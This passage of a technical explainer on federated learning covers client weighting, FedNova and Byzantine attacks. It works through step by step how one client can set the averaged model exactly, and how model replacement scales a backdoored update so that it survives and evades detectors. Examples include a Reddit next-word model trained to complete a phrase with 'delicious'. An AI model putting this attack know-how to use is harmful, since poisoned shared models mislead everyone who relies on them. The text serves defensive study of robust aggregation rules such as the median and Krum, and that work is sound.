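Size-proportional sampling is best here. Uniform sampling with rescaling is unbiased, but it adds so much noise that its mean squared error relative to 0.8 is 0.32, against 0.22 for the biased FedAvg line.

Rescaling also means that the weights don't always add up to 1. In the example, they add up to 0.3 when the server draws the two small clients and to 1.35 when it draws the large one. If the server averages whole models with these weights, all parameters shrink or grow accordingly. Averaging updates avoids this, though the step length still varies from round to round.

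Li and colleagues compared the schemes on MNIST with 100 clients that each held images of two digits. When the clients had the same number of images, both unbiased schemes performed almost identically. When a few clients had most of the images, size-proportional sampling did best and uniform sampling with rescaling became unstable. Having each client multiply its loss by $p_k K$ and then weighting all clients equally stabilised uniform sampling but slowed training.

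If all clients have equally much data, uniform sampling is slightly better, because it never wastes a place by drawing the same client twice. Fraboni and colleagues proved that its convergence guarantee is better when

$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le \frac{1}{K-m+1}$$

With 100 clients and ten per round, this means the standard deviation of the dataset sizes can be at most about 31% of their mean. Dataset sizes on phones vary far more than that. Fraboni and colleagues therefore recommend sampling clients in proportion to their dataset size by default.

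But this requires the server to know the dataset sizes in advance and be able to call on any client. Phones are often unavailable, and Horvath and colleagues note that privacy rules may keep the server from learning how many examples each one holds. Li and colleagues suggest treating the first phones to respond as a uniform sample, but that would over-represent people with fast phones and good connections.

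The general way to correct for clients' unequal chances of selection is to divide each client's weight by its selection probability. *Tackling System and Statistical Heterogeneity for Federated Learning with Adaptive Client Sampling* (2021) shows that if each of $m$ draws picks client $k$ with probability $q_k$, a weight of $p_k/(m q_k)$ on its update makes the result unbiased. Setting $q_k = p_k$ gives size-proportional sampling with equal weights. However, a client with a very small $q_k$ gets a very large weight when it does take part, and on phones nobody knows the probabilities exactly.

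Ignoring how likely each client is to take part can work better than using those probabilities badly. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025), where "agnostic" means that the server doesn't know the probabilities, compared plain averaging with a version weighted by them. Plain averaging reached a lower loss on MNIST and on a linear regression problem, and its lead tended to grow as participation became more uneven.

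### How local steps change the weights

A client's influence also depends on how far its copy of the model moves. FedAvg fixes the number of local epochs $E$ and the batch size $B$, so a client with more examples takes more steps. Client $k$ takes roughly $\tau_k = E n_k/B$ of them. If the learning rate is small, the gradient hardly changes during local training, and the client's update is about $-\eta \tau_k \nabla F_k(w)$. The weighted average of the updates is then

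$$\sum_k p_k \Delta_k \approx -\eta \sum_k p_k \tau_k \nabla F_k(w)$$

The effective weight of client $k$ is thus proportional to $p_k \tau_k$. Both factors are proportional to $n_k$, so the effective weight is proportional to $n_k^2$. A large client gets extra influence through both its weight and its longer update. If two clients have 100 and 400 examples, the intended weights are 20% and 80%, but the effective weights are about 6% and 94%.

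In *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) named this problem objective inconsistency, meaning that FedAvg minimizes a different loss from the intended one. They proved that the gap between the two solutions can be arbitrarily large.

In the earlier calculations with Ann, Ben and Cara, every phone took the same number of steps. If each phone instead goes through its messages once in batches of ten, Ann's takes five steps, Ben's three and Cara's two. With a very small learning rate, the shared model then settles at 3.11 words instead of 3.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, it settles at 3.31, because later steps are shorter and so Ann's extra steps add less. Client drift disappears as the learning rate shrinks, but objective inconsistency remains and, in this example, gets worse.

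The size of the error depends on two things. If $\tilde p_k$ is the effective weight of client $k$, the mismatch between intended and effective weights is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(p_k - \tilde p_k)^2}{\tilde p_k}$$

For the clients with 100 and 400 examples, $\chi^2$ is 0.36. Wang, Liu and colleagues proved an error bound containing a term proportional to $\chi^2\kappa^2$, where $\kappa^2$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ. They also constructed a problem on which an error of this order remains however long training lasts. The term is zero if all clients take the same number of steps or have the same loss function. Differences in hardware can also make the number of steps unequal. If a round lasts a fixed time, for instance, faster phones take more steps, which gives their owners more influence over the model.

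Their correction, FedNova, divides each update by the number of steps behind it before averaging. It then multiplies the result by the weighted average number of steps, so that the model still moves about as far as under FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \Big(\sum_j p_j \tau_j\Big) \sum_k p_k \frac{\Delta_k}{\tau_k}$$

Suppose the client with 100 examples takes 10 steps and the client with 400 examples takes 40. The average weighted by examples is 34 steps, so FedNova multiplies the small client's update by 3.4 and the large client's by 0.85. This correction is exact only for small steps. On the three phones, FedNova settles at 3.83 with a learning rate of 0.01, close to the correct 3.8, but at 4.06 with a learning rate of 0.1. It overcorrects at the higher rate because it treats all of Ann's steps as equally long.

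Wang, Liu and colleagues tested FedNova on CIFAR-10, divided very unevenly among 16 clients. With two local epochs, the clients took between 16 and 408 steps per round. After 100 rounds, FedNova reached 66.3% accuracy and FedAvg 60.7%. When each client ran a random number of epochs between two and five, FedNova reached 73.2% and FedAvg 64.2%. But when the clients also used SCAFFOLD's correction for drift, accuracy was 74.7% with or without FedNova.

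FedNova did worse than FedAvg when Horvath and colleagues trained a model on the lines of Shakespeare's characters, reaching 43.3% accuracy after 1,000 rounds compared with 48.6%. On CIFAR-100, a similar image collection with 100 classes, the two were nearly equal. FedNova shrinks the updates of the clients that have made the most progress. This may lower its accuracy on Shakespeare if, as McMahan and colleagues conjectured, long local training on the largest roles is especially valuable.

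Horvath and colleagues' own method, FedShuffle, divides each client's learning rate by its number of examples, so that large clients take more but shorter steps. It also weights each client's update by the inverse of that client's chance of selection. FedShuffle reached 59.6% accuracy on Shakespeare. Making all clients take the same number of steps also removes the inconsistency, but accuracy was only 37.0% when every client took the average number of steps for its round.

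If the server gives every client the same weight but clients train for a fixed number of epochs, the effective weights are proportional to the number of local steps $\tau_k$, and so to the number of examples $n_k$. When the steps are small, equal weights therefore make every example count about equally, which is what the default weights were meant to do.

*Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues, 2026) tested an elaborate aggregation rule designed to prevent a round from helping some clients at the expense of others. The rule improved on example-weighted FedAvg by 0.78 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.52 on a collection of pet photographs. Plain averaging with equal weights matched the gain on CIFAR-10 and exceeded it on the pet photographs. The default weights may help explain this result. Each client trained for one epoch, so clients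 with more data took more local steps, ranging from 7 to 165 on CIFAR-10. Weighting by examples as well would have given the largest clients far more influence than their share of the data.

### What software does by default

Most software follows the corrected pseudocode. According to Horvath and colleagues, TensorFlow Federated, Google's framework for federated learning, by default divides each selected client's weight by the total weight of the selected clients, and so do other frameworks. Flower, another widely used framework, relies on clients to report their own number of examples, so a client can gain weight by overstating it.

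Clients also usually train for a fixed number of epochs, so an ordinary FedAvg run contains both distortions. Sampling a few clients reduces the influence of large ones and unequal local steps increase it, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. In a round with thousands of phones, the sampling effect is negligible and the effect of local steps remains.

Default client weights also differ between FedAvg and the rules that researchers compare with it. TorchJD, a software library of rules for combining gradients, weights all clients equally unless the user specifies otherwise. Someone who replaces FedAvg's average with one of these rules may change the client weights without noticing, and credit the new rule with an improvement that equal weighting alone would have produced. Gwardys and colleagues avoided this by using the weights $n_k/n$ for both FedAvg and the rule they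 tested.

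## How a single client can take control of the average

Changing the weights does not protect the average from a client that sends a false update. Example weighting, equal weighting and FedNova's correction all multiply each client's update by a weight and add up the results. A client that can send any vector, and whose weight isn't zero, can therefore decide the total. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this with one line of algebra in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. An attacker can use the same algebra to replace the shared model with one that contains a backdoor.

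### The lemma and its proof

Blanchard and colleagues considered a server that collects one gradient per round from each of several machines, as in FedSGD. Their proof doesn't depend on what the vectors represent, so it holds for FedAvg's updates as well. Let $m$ clients take part in a round, and let the server combine their updates with the rule

$$F(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lambda_k \Delta_k$$

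where the weights $\lambda_k$ are fixed numbers other than zero. According to the lemma, a single Byzantine client can make $F$ equal to any vector $U$, whatever the other clients send.

Suppose client $m$ is the Byzantine one. It has to supply the difference between $U$ and what the other clients add to the total. The server will multiply its vector by $\lambda_m$, so it divides the difference by $\lambda_m$ beforehand:

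$$\Delta_m = \frac{1}{\lambda_m}\Big(U - \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \lambda_k \Delta_k\Big)$$

With this vector in the sum, the honest clients' contributions cancel and only $U$ remains, which completes the proof.

The client can pick a new $U$ in every round. If it always picks one that raises the loss, training never converges, no matter how many honest clients take part.

The lemma covers only weights that don't depend on the updates. This includes FedAvg's weights, which depend on how many examples each client has. A rule that bases the weights on the updates can avoid the lemma's result, and most robust aggregation rules do something of this kind. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could also set the Byzantine client's weight to zero, but it would first have to identify that client.

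### Ten clients and one false number

Suppose ten clients have equal weights and the model has one parameter. Nine honest clients send the updates 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4. These add up to 9, so their average is 1. If the tenth client also sent 1, the server would raise the parameter by 1.

The tenth client wants the server to lower the parameter by 5 instead. The ten updates must then add up to −50, so it sends −59:

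$$\frac{0.6 + 0.7 + \dots + 1.4 - 59}{10} = \frac{9 - 59}{10} = -5$$

The client can reach other targets just as easily. Sending 991 makes the average 100. Sending −9 makes it 0, which leaves the parameter unchanged, and a client that cancels the honest updates in every round halts the model's training.

The client can control the average only because nothing limits the size of the number it sends. If its number had to stay between 0.6 and 1.4, the range of the honest updates, it could only move the average between 0.96 and 1.04. Sending nothing wouldn't do much damage either. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, the server counts a missing vector as zero, which would make the average 0.9.

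A faulty client can do the same damage by accident. Computers usually store a model's parameters as 32-bit numbers, where an error in a single bit can turn 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Averaging that with nine honest updates still gives about $1.7 \times 10^{37}$.

### Why a smaller weight doesn't help

Giving each client less weight seems like an obvious remedy, but the attacker can make up for it with a larger vector. Let $p$ be the attacker's weight, and let $a$ be the average of the honest updates, weighted among themselves. If all the weights add up to 1, the attacker reaches the target $U$ by sending

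$$\Delta = a + \frac{U - a}{p}$$

The attacker's update must therefore lie $1/p$ times as far from the honest average as the target does. In the example, the target of −5 is 6 below the honest average of 1, so an attacker with a weight of 0.1 must send an update 60 below that average. The table below gives the update needed to reach the same target with other weights.

| Attacker's weight | Update that moves the average from 1 to −5 |
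|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11 |
| 0.1 | −59 |
| 0.01 | −599 |
| 1/6,500 | −38,999 |

The last row uses the weight of one phone among 6,500 with equal weights, which is how many took part in each round of Gboard's Japanese training. A phone can send −38,999 as easily as −1 because both take four bytes, so small weights help only if something also limits the size of the updates.

Some attackers can also raise their own weight. If the nine honest clients have 100 examples each and the attacker falsely reports 900, its weight under example weighting is 0.5, and an update of −11 is enough. Attackers can exploit other self-reported numbers in the same way. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) examines drones that jointly train a detector for fake GPS signals. The weights depend partly on the accuracy that each drone reports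 for its own model, and the compromised drone gains weight by greatly overstating its accuracy.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the values that someone must replace to push the estimate beyond any bound. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) uses this definition, which goes back to work by Donoho and Huber in 1983. The breakdown point of the mean of $n$ values is $1/n$, because replacing one value is enough. For the median, the middle value, it is about one half.

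Another convention defines the breakdown point as the largest fraction of false values that an estimate can withstand. The mean then always has a breakdown point of 0, and *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) gives 0.4 for the median of ten values. For the same ten values, the first convention gives 0.1 for the mean and 0.5 for the median. The conventions are consistent, because one false value can ruin the mean of ten, while the median withstands four and fails at five.

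A rule can have a high breakdown point and still be useless. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out that an estimate that ignores the data and always returns the same number has a breakdown point of 1. A sensible rule should at least shift its output by the same amount when every input shifts by that amount. No rule with this property has a breakdown point above one half, and the mean's is the lowest possible.

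Federated averaging averages the clients' updates, not their training examples. Suppose one of ten clients is a phone with a single message, and the other nine hold a million messages between them. If clients are weighted by their number of examples, the phone's weight is about one in a million, but it can still move the average any distance by sending a large enough update.

The lemma is stronger than the statement that the mean has the lowest possible breakdown point. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of false values that can push the result arbitrarily far away, while the lemma shows that one client can also choose the exact result. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor needs this precision, because a model with wildly wrong parameters would fail at everything.

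### What the lemma assumes

The proof assumes the attacker can send a vector of any length. If the server in the ten-client example accepted only numbers between −2 and 2, the attacker could bring the average no lower than 0.7. Norm clipping similarly limits each client's influence by scaling down long updates before averaging.

To hit its target exactly, the attacker also has to know what the honest clients send. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine machines know everything about the system, including the other machines' vectors. A phone doesn't see other phones' updates, but a good estimate gets it close to the target. If the attacker's estimate of the honest average is off by some amount, the result misses the target by $1-p$ times that amount, so dividing by a small weight doesn't magnify the error. For example, if the tenth client believes that the honest average is 0.8 instead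 of 1, it sends −57.2, and the overall average is −4.82 instead of −5. An attacker could get an estimate by training honestly on its own data and assuming that the others' updates are similar, though this works less well with non-IID data.

An attacker who only wants to wreck the model needs no estimate. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) describe an attacker who knows every gradient and can send their sum multiplied by a large negative number, which drives training backwards. They also describe an attacker who knows none of the gradients and sends random noise. They tested the noise attack on a network that learned handwritten digits from 20 machines, six of which sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 200. Averaging failed, as they expected, because the six noise vectors give every entry of the average an error with a standard deviation of about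 24, far larger than a typical gradient.

The lemma also assumes that the server accepts every update it receives. Anyone who looked at the ten numbers would notice −59 among values near 1. But under secure aggregation, the server can recover only their total, −50. Its operator might suspect that something had gone wrong but could not tell which client was responsible.

Some of these conditions may not hold in deployed systems. However, an attacker who waits until training has nearly finished does not need an estimate of the honest updates.

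### Replacing the whole model

A model that suddenly fails at everything will attract attention, so an attacker may prefer a backdoor. *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced model replacement, an attack in which one client tries to turn the shared model into a particular backdoored model $X$.

The attacker first trains a copy of the current shared model $w$ on a mixture of correctly labelled examples and backdoor examples. The resulting model $X$ learns the backdoor but behaves normally on other inputs. An ordinary client with these data would send the update $X - w$.

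Sending this update unchanged has little effect. With ten equally weighted clients, the shared model moves only a tenth of the way towards $X$, and honest clients soon undo that change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this the naive approach and use it as their baseline. It amounts to data poisoning, except that the attacker also has some freedom to change the training settings.

In model replacement, the attacker multiplies the update by a factor $\gamma$ before sending it. If the attacker's weight is $p$ and the factor is $1/p$, the weight and the factor cancel, and the new shared model is

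$$w + p \cdot \frac{1}{p}(X - w) + \sum_{\text{honest } k} p_k \Delta_k = X + \sum_{\text{honest } k} p_k \Delta_k$$

This is the lemma's formula without the term that subtracts the honest updates. The attacker doesn't need to know those updates, but the resulting average differs from $X$ by their weighted sum.

The size of this sum depends on the stage of training. In the ten-client example, all the honest updates are positive, as they might be early on, when every client still has the same basic things to learn. An attacker who wants an average of −5 and sends −50 gets −4.1. Later, once the shared model has nearly stopped improving, the honest updates mostly reflect individual habits. They might range from −0.4 to 0.4 and add up to zero, in which case sending −50 gives exactly −5. Individual updates may still be large at this stage, but they point in different directions and tend to cancel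 out.

### The server learning rate

The factor that the attacker needs depends on how the server takes its average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a version of federated averaging with a server learning rate, here written $\eta_s$ to distinguish it from the clients' learning rate. With $K$ clients in total and $m$ of them in the round, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta_s}{K} \sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k$$

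Every selected client has the weight $\eta_s/K$, so full replacement takes a factor of $K/\eta_s$. If $\eta_s = K/m$, each weight is $1/m$ and this is the plain average with equal weights. A lower server learning rate makes the shared model move less than the plain average would. The two main experiments used different settings:

| | CIFAR-10 | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 100 | about 80,000 |
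| Clients per round | 10 | 100 |
| Server learning rate | 1 | 800 |
| Weight of each update | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Weight under plain averaging | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Factor for full replacement | 100 | 100 |

On Reddit, the server therefore took the plain average. On CIFAR-10, it moved the model only a tenth as far, because, according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, some tasks need a lower server learning rate to converge. Reading the old pseudocode as if absent clients had returned the current model gives the same slow version of FedAvg. The attacker on CIFAR-10 had to multiply its update by 100, but 10 would have been enough under plain averaging.

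Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, give the factor for FedAvg with example weighting. Their server learning rate multiplies the weighted average itself, so a value of 1 means plain averaging. If $N$ is the number of examples on all the clients in the round and $n_k$ the number on the attacker's device, the factor is

$$\gamma = \frac{N}{\eta_s n_k}$$

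Suppose nine honest clients have 100 examples each. An attacker with 100 examples needs to scale its update by a factor of 10, and an attacker with 10 examples needs a factor of 91.

These differences make it hard to compare attacks across papers. In a round of ten clients, scaling an update by 10 replaces the whole model under plain averaging, but moves it only a tenth of the way toward the attacker's model under the CIFAR-10 settings above. Newer research has the same problem. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) notes that the original version of DarkFed, another backdoor attack, used a FedAvg that divides by the total number of clients instead of the number in the round.

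The factor must also account for other attackers. Suppose two of ten clients each send −59, while the other eight average 1. The overall average is −11 instead of the intended −5. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* found that when several clients attempted full replacement in one round, gradients were very likely to explode, which prevented further training. In its experiments, it therefore divides the factor by the number of attackers in the round. Sun and colleagues likewise assume that attackers in the same round coordinate and split the update evenly.

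### The experiments of 2018

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and predicting the next word in Reddit posts. One of the image backdoors made the model label cars with a racing stripe as birds. In the Reddit task, an attacker might want the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Both triggers occur naturally, like the green cars in the earlier example.

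Backdoor accuracy is the share of trigger inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. When the server selected the attacker for a single round, backdoor accuracy immediately rose to about 100%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. In another test on the Reddit model, one update planted ten backdoor sentences. The model completed at least 90% of each sentence's test cases as the attacker wanted, and its ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

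Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the spare capacity of neural networks. A network with millions of parameters can learn a few extra associations without losing what it has already learned.

The attack didn't require an exact scaling factor. On the Reddit task, a factor of 100 gives full replacement, but smaller factors, which give the update a smaller norm, still produced high backdoor accuracy. Larger factors did not damage the model's ordinary accuracy. An attacker who doesn't know the number of clients or the server learning rate can therefore find a workable factor by trial and error over several rounds.

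The length of the update also depends on the backdoor. With a factor of 80, planting "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" required an update of length 53.3. The more common word "amazing" required 37.3, and the rarer "palatable" required 89.5. Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" halved the length for "delicious" to 26.7. A common word in an unusual context is the easiest to plant, because the model already tends to predict the word and has learned little about the context. So a limit on update length would stop some backdoors more easily than others.

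Bagdasaryan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can disguise a backdoored update well enough to pass several plausible anomaly detectors.

They also planted a backdoor triggered by an artificial pattern of pixels added to any image. Model replacement succeeded, while data poisoning left backdoor accuracy at 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. However, the attacker needed 20,000 correctly labelled images to train the backdoored model, whereas an average client among 100 would hold 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Sun and colleagues likewise caution that the attacker in their own experiments has examples drawn from the real distribution of the data, which a real attacker may find hard to get.

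### Repeated attacks

An attacker who controls several clients gets more chances to take part in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the mean backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds for different numbers of compromised clients. On CIFAR-10, one compromised client among 100 achieved the same high backdoor accuracy with model replacement as 20 did with data poisoning.

On the Reddit dataset, eight compromised clients among 80,000 were enough to reach a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%. The server selected 100 clients per round, so on average it would select one of the eight only once every 100 rounds. The result therefore depended on the backdoor surviving for many rounds after a single attack. An accuracy of 50% is also high for this task, since even a good model predicts only about 20% of next words correctly.

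The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many clients data poisoning would need to match this. The introduction gives 400, the results section gives 2.5% of the clients, which would be 2,000, and another version of the paper gives 4,000. Even 400 is 50 times the number needed for model replacement, so model replacement has the advantage in every case, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

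### How long a backdoor lasts

After the attack, honest clients continue to train the shared model, and backdoor accuracy gradually declines. The earlier example with Ann, Ben and Cara shows how quickly honest training can undo a false update. Suppose Cara's phone sets the shared prediction to −100 words in one round and sends honest updates from then on. With five local steps and a learning rate of 0.1, each round removes about two thirds of the remaining error. After five rounds, the prediction is back at 3.4 words, close to the best value of 3.8.

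A backdoor in a neural network can last much longer, because honest examples may hardly affect the parameters that encode it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors with rare trigger sentences persisted for this reason. For example, if few people write about pasta from Astoria, few updates change what the model predicts after that phrase.

Timing also affects how long a backdoor lasts. In an experiment that trained the Reddit model for 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Early in training, the honest clients' updates push the model strongly in a shared direction, which overwrites the backdoor. Later, their updates mostly cancel out, which makes an attack more precise and also helps the backdoor survive. But clients can't choose when the server selects them, so an attacker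 with one phone may never be selected at the right time.

The CIFAR-10 results may overstate how long backdoors survive under plain averaging. With the server learning rate of 1, honest updates also moved the shared model only a tenth as far as under plain averaging, so they probably took more rounds to remove a backdoor. The Reddit results don't have this problem.

Backdoors are also harder to maintain if honest clients have correctly labelled examples of the trigger inputs. Sun and colleagues ran experiments on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones, while honest clients could have the same sevens with the right label. An attacker took part in every round in one setting, equivalent to compromising 3.3% of all clients, and in every tenth round in another, equivalent to 0.33%. Even without any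 defence, the attack's success depended largely on the fraction of clients compromised, and it declined when that fraction was below 1%. Sun and colleagues concluded that an attack needs a large number of attackers to be reasonably successful.

Their result is consistent with the lemma. An attacker can set the shared model to almost anything in a round it takes part in, but the change is harder to maintain if other clients' data train the model to do the opposite. The eight clients in the Reddit experiment did so well partly because honest users' data contained little related to the planted sentences.

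### Model replacement in later research

Researchers still use model replacement to test defences. *CARVY-FL* (2026), which proposes a voting-based defence, takes a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat because this combination can succeed without noticeably lowering ordinary accuracy. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) uses the same scaling to strengthen two attacks. One trains on mislabelled examples to lower overall accuracy, and the other plants a backdoor triggered by a white box in the corner of an image. With a server learning rate of 1 and equal aggregation weights, the attacker multiplies its update by the number of clients.

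Some experiments scale the update by less than full replacement requires. In the study of GPS detectors on drones, the compromised drone multiplies its update by only 3. It also poisons part of its training data so that its model accepts fake signals as real. The poisoning creates the backdoor, and the scaling reduces how much the other drones' updates dilute it.

Opinions differ on how realistic model replacement is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes it as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems than an attack in which malicious clients send backdoored updates over many rounds. The slower attack doesn't require high-level access to the system or control over the training process, but a backdoor from only one client may fade as the others continue training.

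## Aggregation rules that replace the average

If the server takes the median of the ten updates in the earlier example instead of their average, it gets 0.95, close to the honest clients' average of 1. The result is the same whether the tenth client sends −59 or −59 billion. The lemma of Blanchard and colleagues doesn't apply to the median, because the values of the updates determine which ones count.

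In research on such rules, $n$ is the number of clients in a round, not the number of examples, and $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients that a rule should withstand. The server usually has to set $f$ in advance, when the true number of Byzantine clients is unknown.

### Robustness as pointing downhill

Blanchard and colleagues assumed that honest clients send independent random gradients from the same distribution, each correct on average. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $V$ a random honest gradient and $A$ the rule's output. For an angle $\alpha$ of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, the rule is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient if two conditions hold, whatever the $f$ Byzantine clients send:

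1. $\langle \mathbb{E}A, g\rangle \ge (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 > 0$
2. For $r = 2, 3, 4$, a combination of the honest gradients' moments of total order $r$ limits $\mathbb{E}\|A\|^r$.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart. The first condition therefore requires that a small step in the direction opposite the output reduce the loss on average. The second prevents Byzantine clients from making the output fluctuate much more than honest gradients do.

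Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, meets this definition if $n > 2f+2$ and the honest gradients are accurate enough. Their total standard deviation must be less than $\|g\|/\eta$, where

$$\eta^2 = 2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)$$

With ten clients and one Byzantine client, $\eta$ is about 4.8, so the noise must stay below 21% of the gradient's length. The nine honest updates in the example have a standard deviation of about 26% of their mean. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even this simple case, although Krum handles it well.

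The noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so clients can reduce it by using larger batches. But as training approaches an optimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise generally doesn't, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem as showing that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat.

### Robustness as closeness to the honest average

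Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, objected that the field's guarantees depended on assumptions about noise that often fail in practice. These assumptions also differed between papers, which made the rules hard to compare. The paper proposed a condition that does not involve probability. Under this condition, the distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest updates must be at most $\lambda$ times the largest distance between any two honest updates.

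Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced the largest distance with the variance, which gives a tighter bound. A rule $A$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any group $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\|A(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

Here $\bar x_S$ is the group's average. The squared error may be at most $\kappa$ times the variance within the group, so a smaller $\kappa$ is better. The inequality has to hold for every group of this size because the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

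In the example, the nine honest updates have a variance of 0.067. The median's squared error is 0.0025, or 0.04 times the variance. The plain average, −5, has a squared error of 36, or 540 times the variance, and the tenth client could make this ratio arbitrarily large.

But if the client that sent −59 was honest and the one that sent 1.4 was Byzantine, the honest average is −5.71, and the median differs from it by 6.66. The squared error of 44 is still only 0.125 times the variance of the honest updates, which is now much larger. So a robust rule can end up far from the honest average when honest clients disagree strongly.

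This definition displaced the earlier one for several reasons. It describes the rule alone, so a mathematician can check it without knowing anything about the loss or the noise. It makes sense for non-IID data, whereas the first definition assumes that all honest gradients come from one distribution. It also gives a number that feeds directly into a convergence guarantee. If each honest client sends its full gradient in each of $T$ rounds, Allouah and colleagues prove that training finds a model $\hat w$ with

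$$\|\nabla \ell(\hat w)\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L(\ell(w_0)-\ell^*)}{T}$$

where $\ell$ is the honest clients' average loss, $\ell^*$ its lower limit, $G^2$ a bound on the variance of their gradients, and $L$ a bound on how quickly the gradient of $\ell$ changes. The second term disappears as training continues, but the first remains. The theorem applies to FedSGD, in which clients send gradients. The definition itself applies to any vectors, including the updates in FedAvg.

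The definition still did not give each rule a single $\kappa$, because a rule that is robust with one $\kappa$ is also robust with any larger one. A large published $\kappa$ might therefore reflect a loose proof rather than a weak rule. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define $\kappa^*$ as the smallest $\kappa$ for which a rule is robust and treat earlier results as upper bounds on it.

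### Why no rule survives when half the clients are Byzantine

Suppose five of ten clients send 0 and the other five send 1. If the first five are honest, their variance is zero, so a robust rule must return exactly 0. If the other five are honest, it must return exactly 1. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so no rule can do both. Allouah and colleagues extend this argument to every case where at least half the clients are Byzantine.

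A similar construction shows that when fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, no rule has a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. With ten clients, this limit is 0.125 for one Byzantine client, 0.75 for three and 2 for four.

A server with its own trusted data can tolerate half or more of the clients being malicious, because it can test each update against that data instead of only comparing the updates with each other.

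### The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter of the update separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the $n$ values that the clients sent for each parameter. The trimmed mean removes a fixed share of the largest values and the same share of the smallest, then averages the rest. To withstand $f$ Byzantine clients, the server has to cut at least $f$ values at each end, since it doesn't know whether those clients will send values that are too large or too small.

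The median of the ten values is 0.95, halfway between the fifth (0.9) and the sixth (1.0). The trimmed mean with one value cut at each end drops −59 and 1.4 and averages the other eight, which also gives 0.95. If the tenth client sends a huge positive number instead, both rules return 1.05, so that client can move either result only between 0.95 and 1.05.

The median and the trimmed mean both tolerate any number of Byzantine clients below half. They also need little computation. The median takes time proportional to $nd$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and the trimmed mean takes slightly longer because it sorts the values.

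Yin and colleagues also worked out how much accuracy Byzantine clients must cost. They assumed that each client holds $s$ examples, all from the same source, and that a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients is Byzantine. On strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere like a bowl, the learned parameters then have an error of at least the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$$

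The first term is the error added by the Byzantine clients, and the second is the ordinary error from having only $ns$ examples. With 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, and 400 examples per client, both terms are 0.005, so the attackers roughly double the error if constants are ignored. The trimmed mean achieves this rate. The bound for the median has an additional term of $1/s$, or 0.0025 here, which matters only if clients have few examples compared with the number of clients.

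### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum returns one client's entire update. Blanchard and colleagues arrived at it by combining two simpler ideas that don't work well on their own.

One rule picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Two colluding clients can defeat it. Suppose eight honest clients send values close to 1, one Byzantine client sends 1,001 to pull the average up, and the other sends 112, which is close to that average. The sum of squared distances is about 889,000 for 112 and about 1,012,000 for each honest update, so the server picks 112.

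Another idea was to examine every group of $n-f$ updates, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of Byzantine ones, and choose the most tightly packed group. This ignores distant updates, but the number of groups grows rapidly. With 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, there are about $5\times10^{20}$ groups.

Krum instead looks at each update's nearest neighbours:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
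2. It gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours.
3. It returns the update with the lowest score. If several tie, it takes the one from the client with the lowest identifier.

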